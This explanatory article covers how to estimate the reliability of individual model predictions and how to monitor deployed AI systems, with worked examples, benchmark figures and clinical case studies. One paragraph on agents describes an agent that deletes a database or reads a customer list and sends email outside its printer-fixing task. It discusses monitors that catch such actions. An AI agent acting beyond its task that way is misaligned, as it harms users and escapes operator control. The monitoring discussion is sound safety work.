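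Both kinds of detector depend on how they measure distance. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, object that ordinary straight-line distance often ignores what matters to the model. A small shadow on the lung in an X-ray may change the diagnosis but alters only a few pixel values, far fewer than the thousands altered by shifting the whole image a few pixels to the left, which leaves the diagnosis the same.

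A model can also be right about an unusual case and wrong about an ordinary one. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, therefore combine measurements of how far a case is from its nearest training records and how much the answers in those records disagree. A judge could use the result to justify ignoring a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, for instance because the data contained hardly anyone like this defendant. Because the scores describe the dataset, they apply to any model trained on it, but they cannot detect an error that only one of those models makes.

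### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Schulam and Saria test a prediction by asking how much it would change if the model had learned from slightly different data. The classical way to measure this is the bootstrap. Statisticians draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, so that some records repeat and others are left out, and train a new model on it. They repeat this many times, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

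Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), trains the model once and estimates what the other models would have been:

1. For each training record, calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows how the error on that record would change if each parameter changed slightly.
2. Calculate the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Add a small constant along its diagonal if necessary, so that it has an inverse.
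3. Draw random weights w. Each weight is the number of times that a record appears in a resampled dataset.
4. Estimate the parameters that retraining on this dataset would have produced: θ* = θ − H⁻¹L(w − 1), where θ is the trained parameters and L is the table of gradients.
5. Make the prediction again with θ*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. The standard deviation of the predictions is the uncertainty score.

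For example, suppose three patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4 and 9 days, and a model predicts the average, 5 days, for everyone. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradients are 3, 1 and −4, and H is 3. If the resampled dataset contains the first patient once, the second not at all and the third twice, the formula gives 5 − (0 − 1 − 4)/3 = 6.67 days, which is exactly the average of 2, 9 and 9. For a neural network the result is only approximate, because the curvature of the loss changes with the parameters.

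Schulam and Saria also show that, with enough records, the square of the score is approximately a weighted sum of past errors:

σ²(x) ≈ Σ rᵢ² × k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = [g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(xᵢ)]²

Here rᵢ is the model's error on training record i, and g(x) is how much the prediction for x changes with each parameter. The weight k is large when the same parameter changes would move the predictions for both x and record i. Large errors on similar records therefore raise the score, which satisfies the local fit criterion. H⁻¹ accounts for the density criterion because it is large for combinations of parameters that the training data barely determine. In the hospital example, every k is 1/9, so σ² is (9 + 1 + 16)/9, or 2.9, and the score is 1.7 days.

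The formula also shows two weaknesses in the score. If a network has memorised its training data, every rᵢ is close to zero, and so is the score for any new case, however strange. The score also doesn't measure pure chance. A model trained on a million tosses of a fair coin will estimate 50% heads whichever tosses are resampled, so its score is tiny, but anyone who bets on a single toss will still lose half the time.

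### How well the score finds errors

Schulam and Saria tried RUE on eight standard datasets covering subjects such as house prices, concrete, wine and yachts. They split each dataset at random twenty times and trained a small network with 50 hidden neurons on each split. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a certain tolerance, which they varied. They calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

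For most datasets and tolerances, RUE did better than three alternatives that also work on a finished model. One of them, the Laplace approximation, uses the Hessian but not the past errors, so its lower scores suggest that local fit adds useful information. On the building energy-use data, RUE separated right from wrong predictions well at every tolerance. On the power-plant data, however, every method had an AUC below 0.56 at every tolerance, hardly better than the 0.5 of random guessing. The errors there may have been mostly due to chance, and resampling cannot detect such errors.

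Methods that build uncertainty into training did better than RUE at predicting the range of likely values. Deep ensembles, which train several networks and compare their predictions, beat RUE on all eight datasets, though the ensemble results came from an earlier paper and may have used different training sets. Unlike these methods, RUE can audit a model that someone else has already trained, provided they also supply the training data.

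The memory and computation the method needs rise steeply with the size of the model. For d parameters and n records, it stores d² numbers for the Hessian and n × d for the gradients, and inverting the Hessian takes around d³ operations. The house-price network has about 750 parameters, so its Hessian has some 560,000 entries. For a language model with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries. Schulam and Saria list approximations that avoid storing the whole matrix, but they did not test them.

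### The trust score

A cheaper check ignores the model's parameters and looks only at its answer. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first discard the training records in the sparsest regions of each class, since these may be outliers. They then define the trust score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If a patient is at a distance of 2 from the nearest septic patient and 6 from the nearest patient without sepsis, a prediction of sepsis gets a trust score of 3. A prediction of no sepsis gets 0.33, a warning that it may be unreliable.

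The score resembles local fit, except that it compares the prediction with the labels of nearby cases instead of looking up the model's past errors. It is a poor test of density, because a patient at distances of 200 and 600 also gets a score of 3, although no training record is nearby. A hospital that relies on trust scores should therefore check density separately.

On five small datasets and with three types of classifier, the trust score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On three image datasets, it did little or no better than the classifier's confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on a fourth, with 100 object classes, essentially negative. Distances between images are less informative than distances between rows of a table, even when measured inside the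 network.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. Even that classifier will be wrong about some patients if the records lack the necessary information. A later method combines information from a case's neighbours with the classifier's own output. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) reports that, in a test on credit-card defaults, this method generally lowered the scores of wrong predictions, most strongly where training records were plentiful.

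### Deciding when to abstain

These scores only rank outputs, so someone still has to choose the threshold at which the system abstains, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. A stricter threshold lowers both the risk (the error rate among the cases the system answers) and the coverage (the share of cases it answers).

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong. Each wrong answer costs $100, and each human review costs $5. For simplicity, we assume the reviewer is always right.

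| Answer if confidence is at least | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 60 | 6.0% | $6,000 |
| 0.70 | 95% | 40 | 4.2% | $4,250 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 20 | 2.4% | $2,750 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 9 | 1.3% | $2,400 |
| 0.99 | 50% | 3 | 0.6% | $2,800 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.95, which follows from the costs if the model's confidence p is well calibrated. Answering costs (1 − p) × $100 on average and a review costs $5, so the system should abstain whenever p is below 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. If the reviewer gets 5% of the difficult cases wrong, those errors raise the average cost of a review to $10, and the best threshold falls to 0.90.

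Abstaining helps only if the score picks out the cases the model gets wrong. The measured risk is also uncertain, because with nine errors in 700 answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%. A hospital that needs it below 2% would have to test more cases.

Abstentions may also be more common for some groups of patients than others. A density check will reject a larger share of patients from groups that are rare in the training data, and these patients will wait longer if reviewers are busy. Waiting may be better for them than getting a bad prediction, but the hospital should count both abstentions and errors by group.

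Some errors will pass any threshold because the model is confident but wrong. Saria and Subbaswamy call these "unknown unknowns" and suggest asking people to look for them, for example through crowdsourcing.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a 90% guarantee, the procedure might go like this:

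1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case by how badly the model disagrees with the true label, for example 1 minus its confidence in that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at most 0.8, which here means every label with a confidence of at least 0.2.

If the model assigns a scan probabilities of 55% for a tumour, 30% for a cyst and 15% for healthy tissue, the prediction set is {tumour, cyst}. A clinic could pass a case to a physician whenever the set has more than one label.

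If the new case comes from the same process as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the true label. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets.

The 90% is an average over all cases. A method that covers 95% of the majority and 45% of a group making up a tenth of patients still reaches 90% overall. Shahbazi and Asudeh criticise conformal prediction for this, since warnings matter most for poorly represented groups. The guarantee also does not apply separately to cases whose prediction set has one label, so a clinic that acts only on those cases has to measure their error rate itself.

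The proof relies on a new case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is no longer true under distribution shift. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model's confidence in the true label falls below 0.2 for a quarter of the new scans. The sets now contain the right answer only 75% of the time, but they may look no different. If only the mix of patients has changed, developers can restore the guarantee by reweighting the 99 cases, provided they know how the mix changed. If the relationship between scans and diagnoses has changed, they need new labelled cases. Detecting a shift usually requires alarms that monitor the whole stream of cases.

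### Confidence in language models

Both criteria are hard to apply directly to a language model. The training text is enormous and usually not public, so an outsider cannot check whether a question resembles it. A company could approximate local fit by keeping a graded record of past answers and looking up the grades for the requests most similar to a new one. More often, developers rely on one of three signals from the model itself.

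Checking token probabilities takes the least computation. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But this measures how likely the wording is, which may have little to do with whether the answer is true. A 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of 99% has a total probability of only 13%, even if every fact in it is correct. Developers can look only at the tokens that carry the fact, such as a date, but their probabilities may still be misleading. Jiang et al. and Schulam and Saria both cite 2017 research that found large neural networks' raw probabilities were poorly calibrated.

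Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. This works even when the provider does not disclose token probabilities, but the stated number is itself generated text. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence had become better calibrated, but not always better at separating successes from failures.

The third signal is agreement. A developer asks the model the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning, and withholds the answer if fewer than, say, eight agree. This costs ten times as much to run and catches only errors that vary between attempts. METR's data showed that an agent's repeated runs on a task mostly end the same way, so this check would miss many errors. Repeated sampling varies the model's choice of words, not the training data as RUE does, so a model that has learned a false date may give it all ten times.

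### Guessing when a model does not know

A language model can also abstain by saying that it does not know. The company Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In October 2026 the company replaced it with a harder version, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

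Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is every question the model did not get right, so a rate of 59% means the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of its answers were wrong.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
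|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 92% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 51% | Original |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | v1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | v1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | v1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | v1.1 |

The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, and those on the original test come from Artificial Analysis (2026), published in September. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% does not show that OpenAI's models got worse. The effort setting may also affect the rate. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's launch, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11%, compared with 4% at medium effort in the table.

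A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. The most knowledgeable model also does not necessarily guess least. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

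Whether guessing improves a model's score depends on how the test treats wrong answers. If only accuracy counts, a model loses nothing by guessing and will sometimes be right. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. Suppose a model does not know 30% of the answers and would guess correctly on 30% of those. Always guessing instead of declining to answer adds 9 points of accuracy, which raises the index by 0.9 points, but it also raises the hallucination rate from 0% to 100%, which lowers the index by 5 points.

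A buyer can compare models by their coverage and risk. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 9 unanswered or partly answered, so its coverage is 91% and its risk about 13%. A hypothetical model that knows only 50 of the answers, but has a hallucination rate of 4% on the other 50, gets 2 wrong and leaves 48 unanswered, so its coverage is 52% and its risk about 4%. If looking up a missing answer costs $5 and acting on a wrong one costs $100, the hypothetical model costs $440 per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $1,245. If a wrong answer costs only $10, Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper, at $165 against $260.

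## Monitoring a system in use

Scores for single outputs cannot show whether a system as a whole is getting worse. If a sepsis model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, each new error may look just like the old ones. To notice the change, a hospital has to follow many cases over time. It can watch four things:

| What to watch | Examples | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
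| Inputs | Patients' ages, scanner settings, length of requests | At once | Many changes do no harm |
| Outputs | Number of alerts, average confidence, tool calls | At once | The number of alerts may stay the same while more of them are wrong |
| Human overrides | Dismissed alerts, corrected scans, cancelled refunds | Minutes to days | People may stop checking |
| Outcomes | Confirmed diagnoses, repaid loans | Days to years, or never | Acting on an output can change the outcome |

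Outcomes are the most direct evidence of accuracy, but they arrive last. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) notes that a diagnosis may take months and that paying experts to label cases continuously can cost too much. For software that reads scans, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, suggests comparing its output with the radiologist's final report.

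If the software works alone, its results can't be compared with a radiologist's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays that the software passes as normal. If they found no abnormalities in a sample of 299, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 of the X-rays passed as normal are abnormal.

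Outcome records can also make a useful model look bad, because treatment prompted by a correct alert can prevent the outcome the model predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help. A model raises 100 alerts, 50 of them for these patients, and prompt treatment keeps 40 of the 50 from deteriorating. The records then show 10 correct alerts out of 100 instead of 50, and the model appears to have caught 10 of 60 deteriorating patients (17%) instead of 50 of 100.

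Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = recorded share + (share of all patients saved through alerts / share of patients with alerts)

Here that is 0.10 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.50. The correction worked well in simulations, but a hospital can use it only if it knows how many patients the extra treatment saved. To estimate that number, the hospital must assume, without being able to test it, that no unrecorded factor affected both who got treatment and who recovered. It could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients, but that is hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts.

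### A two-sample drift test

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, applied one to chest X-ray classifiers:

1. Take 200 X-rays from a reference period and 200 recent ones.
2. Run each through the classifier, record the 1,024 numbers that the network computes just before its answer, and compress them to 64.
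3. Pass these through 256 random wave-shaped functions, so that the test can detect changes in the spread of the data as well as in its average.
4. Average the results for each batch and calculate the squared distance between the two averages.
5. Mix the 400 X-rays, split them at random into two groups of 200, and calculate the distance again. Do this 999 times.
6. Count how many of the random splits gave a distance at least as large as the real one. If this number is b, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

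If b is 9, the p-value is 0.01, so a distance this large would occur about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. With an alarm threshold of 0.05, the test raised one or two false alarms in each set of 30 trials on unaltered images, about as many as expected.

Monitoring can miss large changes when batches are small. Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients in a set of X-rays. With 500 images, the p-value never dropped below 0.1, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also depended on which group of patients increased. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference.

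### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A threshold of 0.05 means a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs the test. If a hospital tests a new batch every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Daily tests would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and testing 20 features daily would produce about one a day. Staff would soon ignore the alarms, as Meta's engineers did with their data alerts.

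The hospital could divide the threshold by the number of tests, which for a year of weekly tests gives 0.05/52, or 0.00096. But the smallest p-value possible with 999 random splits is 0.001, so the test could never raise an alarm. More splits would solve that problem, but the stricter threshold would still make real changes harder to detect. The hospital would also have to decide beforehand when to stop testing, because any fixed threshold eventually produces a false alarm if testing continues.

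### A sequential test

Sequential tests allow a check after every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes and let people check continuously without raising the false alarm rate. They use margins of error that are valid at all times simultaneously. A simpler test works on a similar principle. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 10% and wants to know if it has doubled:

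1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Whenever the model is wrong, multiply the score by 2 (20% divided by 10%).
3. Whenever it is right, multiply the score by 0.889 (80% divided by 90%).
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

At an error rate of 10%, the score does not grow on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the hospital checks after every patient for ten years. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm comes after about 73 cases on average.

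In this version, the score shrinks towards zero while the model works well, which delays detection of a later failure. If the error rate doubled after 1,000 good cases, the score would take about 900 more cases to recover and reach 20. Engineers usually prevent the score from shrinking this far by resetting it to 1 whenever it drops below 1, a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so they choose a minimum for the average number of cases between false alarms.

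| Alarm threshold | Average number of cases between false alarms | Average delay if errors double to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least 100 | Up to about 110 cases |
| 1,000 | At least 1,000 | Up to about 160 cases |
| 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Up to about 210 cases |

The actual intervals between false alarms are usually much longer than these minimums. Raising the threshold tenfold delays detection by only about 50 more cases, which is worthwhile for a busy hospital but not for a clinic that would take a year to see that many such patients.

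Smaller deteriorations take longer to detect. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the delay grew with the inverse square of the rise in error, so a rise half as large took about four times as long to detect. Similarly, if the hospital redesigns the simple test to look for a rise from 10% to 15%, the test needs about 255 cases instead of 73.

All these delays are measured in labelled cases, so if diagnoses take six weeks to confirm, the alarm comes six weeks later. Scheduled reviews can be slower still. The example plan in *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, has quarterly reviews and requires a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence shifts by more than 10%. A model that failed the day after a review could run for three months before the next one.

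### Estimating accuracy without labels

A well-calibrated model's average confidence equals its expected accuracy. When such a model averages 92% confidence over 1,000 hospital cases, about 920 of its answers should be correct. If the average drops to 85% after the hospital installs a new scanner, so does the estimated accuracy. However, the new scanner may also have made the model less well calibrated. Its average confidence on the new images could then be 95% when its accuracy is only 70%.

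Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) combines this with a sequential test. As Badea and colleagues describe the method, developers use labelled cases to choose a cut-off for the estimated error, so that most cases above it really do have large errors, and then track the share of new cases above it. They got poor results from a simplified version, but their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, so those results are not good evidence against the method.

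No method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can detect a pure concept shift, where the right answers change but the inputs do not. Accuracy estimated this way stays the same while the real accuracy falls.

A small random sample of labels can correct such an estimate. Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 12% over 10,000 cases. Experts label 200 of them and find errors in 14%, but the second model had estimated 10% for those 200. Its estimate was 4 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 16%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to sequential monitoring, aiming to detect harmful shifts quickly while limiting false alarms. The approach reduces the number of labels needed only if the second model's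 estimates track the real errors reasonably well.

### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

Badea and colleagues showed that a valid drift alarm can be irrelevant to a model's accuracy. They altered the numbers inside two classifiers only in ways that don't affect the final layer's results, so every output stayed the same to at least twelve decimal places. The drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and the same test on the outputs raised none.

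The researchers also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. They then tested whether such signals predicted harm, measured as the change in the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Shifts in the internal numbers predicted this change no better than guessing the average change every time. The shift in the average output probability predicted it with less than half the error of that guess, but predicted losses in AUC and F1 less accurately than guessing the average loss. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it wants to detect before choosing a signal.

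The opposite failure occurred in a follow-up on two other networks, where the researchers shifted the outputs directly. In the four trials with the larger shifts, the Brier score got worse and the output test raised an alarm, but the test on internal numbers did not. All these changes were artificial, and the two main classifiers were weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's minimum of 0.75. The follow-up networks had AUCs above 0.75 and showed the same mismatch between drift and harm.

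Output tests can miss problems too. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* points out that they don't detect any change that harms performance but leaves the overall distribution of outputs the same. For example, after a change of scanner, a model that used to mark 10% of scans as suspicious may still mark 10%, but mark the wrong ones.

Kore and colleagues studied a naturally occurring change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The average AUC of a classifier for 14 conditions hardly changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

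The drift was harmless as measured by the AUC, but the AUC could not show whether the classifier was missing COVID-19, which was not one of the 14 conditions. The average also hid changes in individual conditions. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for some conditions moved more. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to collect new labels. That seems the right use for them, as long as the hospital also labels some cases when there is no alarm.

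### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reported poor results at a large academic centre, the University of Michigan. The study compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. The model caught 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. About 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

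Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned partly to predict what doctors had already recognised. The Michigan researchers excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. A drift test that compared new data with old would not have revealed this fault, because it was there from the beginning.

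Sepsis alerts became more frequent when the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

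Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. For the comparison, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

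| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Even at the best site, though, about three in four of the new version's alerts were false. The thresholds also show why each hospital has to monitor its own results. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

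These figures may be somewhat too favourable. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted both orders. An alert could then be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted, which is the reverse of the bias that Ansari and colleagues describe. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version came into use, which suggests that the effect was small. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

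### People as detectors

Users often notice failures that no statistical test is set up to detect. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists. Staff now also check weekly counts of each algorithm's runs. Two of these counts dropped to zero, one because a type of scan had a new description and the software no longer sent it to the algorithm. An accuracy measure would not have helped, because there were no outputs to score.

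Counts of human reactions, such as reviews and overrides, also need interpretation. Reviews of one Mayo algorithm's results rose suddenly because a new user was clicking on the wrong results by mistake. A fall in overrides could mean that a model has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Having a second person review a random sample without seeing the model's output would help show which.

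Ordinary users rarely report confident errors that look plausible. Saria and Subbaswamy cite *Beat the Machine* (2011), in which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence. A company might pay $1 for any verified error and $10 for one made with over 95% confidence. It should pay only once for each kind of error, or workers will submit many versions of the same one. Because the workers search for failures deliberately, their success rate does not measure how often ordinary users encounter failures.

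Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are hard to record. If a self-driving car has to keep two metres from people and a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car's log may show that it kept that distance. To count this as a near miss, engineers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

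Agents' actions need to be checked before they take effect, because an agent may have already deleted a database by the time a user complains. Pan and colleagues recommend fixed rules that block clearly forbidden actions and a monitor that looks for sequences of steps that are individually ordinary but do not fit the task. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may both be routine, but an agent asked to fix a printer should do neither. Operators can judge such monitoring by how many severe actions it misses, how many false alarms it raises, how long detection takes, and what share of unsafe actions it stops in time.

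### From a report to a checked repair

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) makes sure that somebody follows up each report. Staff record the failure, find its cause, correct it, and check that the correction worked. If it did not, they reopen the case. One of the Mayo Clinic's failures went through most of these steps, although Cook and colleagues do not call the process FRACAS. It involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain for three-dimensional images.

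1. Report: Specialists who review the outlines filed tickets when the algorithm produced none. They then had to draw the outline themselves, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44.
2. Analysis: Each ticket looked like a separate problem, so the team examined them together at its 2024 annual review. Many of the failures involved scans from a new type of CT scanner. The underlying cause was the large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce, which the algorithm's training data had not included.
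3. Corrective action: The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began to develop a new model for them.
4. Check: The change reduced the load on the computers. It also ended delays from large scans that had often run for over an hour before failing.

The monthly failure rate rose for much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, so anyone watching only the average could have missed the trend.

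Excluding the difficult scans is only a partial repair. It lowers the failure rate, but the algorithm is no better at handling those scans, and specialists still have to outline them by hand. A complete check would count the excluded scans separately and compare failures per 1,000 scans of each type before and after the change. The case should stay open until the new model passes that check.

### Why incident databases give causes but no rates

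Public incident databases collect accounts of failures from many organisations, so a team starting an FMEA can look up how similar systems have failed. Pan and colleagues use these databases only to classify causes, because the accounts do not include exposure.

Missing reports make comparisons even less reliable. Suppose a database lists 40 failures of system A, which handled 40 million tasks, and 10 of system B, which handled 1 million. B has ten times as many reported failures per task. But if users report 1 in 100 of A's failures and 1 in 5 of B's, the true rates are 100 per million for A and 50 per million for B, so A fails twice as often. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* finds that reports on medical devices are also often incomplete, late and without denominators, and that researchers mainly use them to spot trends and form hypotheses.

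### Legal duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

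California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

In the United States, makers of medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device, generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury after learning that their product may have caused it. The deadline does little when a sepsis model misses patients without anyone noticing, because the company doesn't know of any harm to report. Planned monitoring also seems to be rare. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration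 had a plan for surveillance after release.

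## Deciding when to update a model

Monitoring can show that a model has got worse, but somebody still has to decide whether an update is worth its cost. Maintenance engineers have three policies for a part such as a bearing, and each has a counterpart for models.

| Policy | When an engineer replaces a bearing | When a team updates a model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | After it fails | After users or outcome records reveal failures |
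| Scheduled | After a set number of running hours | Every week, month or quarter |
| Condition-based | When its vibration passes a limit | When its error rate or a drift measure passes a threshold |

The Mayo Clinic's repair of its artery algorithm was corrective, because specialists had already filed tickets about missing outlines. Waiting for failures before updating a model is a better policy for film recommendations than for sepsis alerts, because a bad film recommendation does little harm.

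Scheduled replacement makes sense only for parts that fail more often as they get older. If the failure rate is constant, a new bearing is as likely to fail in the next hour as an old one, so replacing the old one wastes money. Likewise, retraining a model on a schedule makes sense only if its errors increase with age.

### How models age

A model's errors usually increase as it ages. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays and share prices. The researchers trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a random later date, and divided the later error by the error at release. They left out datasets with abrupt changes and models that were poor from the start. Errors still grew with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset,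 although that figure includes slight increases as well as large ones.

Models trained on the same data can lose accuracy in very different ways. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a form of linear regression stayed accurate throughout. In some models, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so a monitor that tracks only the average would miss the change. The length of the training period also mattered. A network trained on three months of weather data instead of a full year had errors that rose and fell with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

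A fixed model can only become less accurate if the cases it receives, or the right answers to them, change, so the researchers seem to go too far in calling ageing a separate phenomenon from data drift. But they are right that the amount of drift does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose, because some models are much more sensitive to drift than others. A developer can measure this sensitivity before release by training candidate models on old data and testing them on each later month. Plotting the results helps the developer choose a model and estimate roughly how soon it will need retraining.

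### What retraining costs and what it saves

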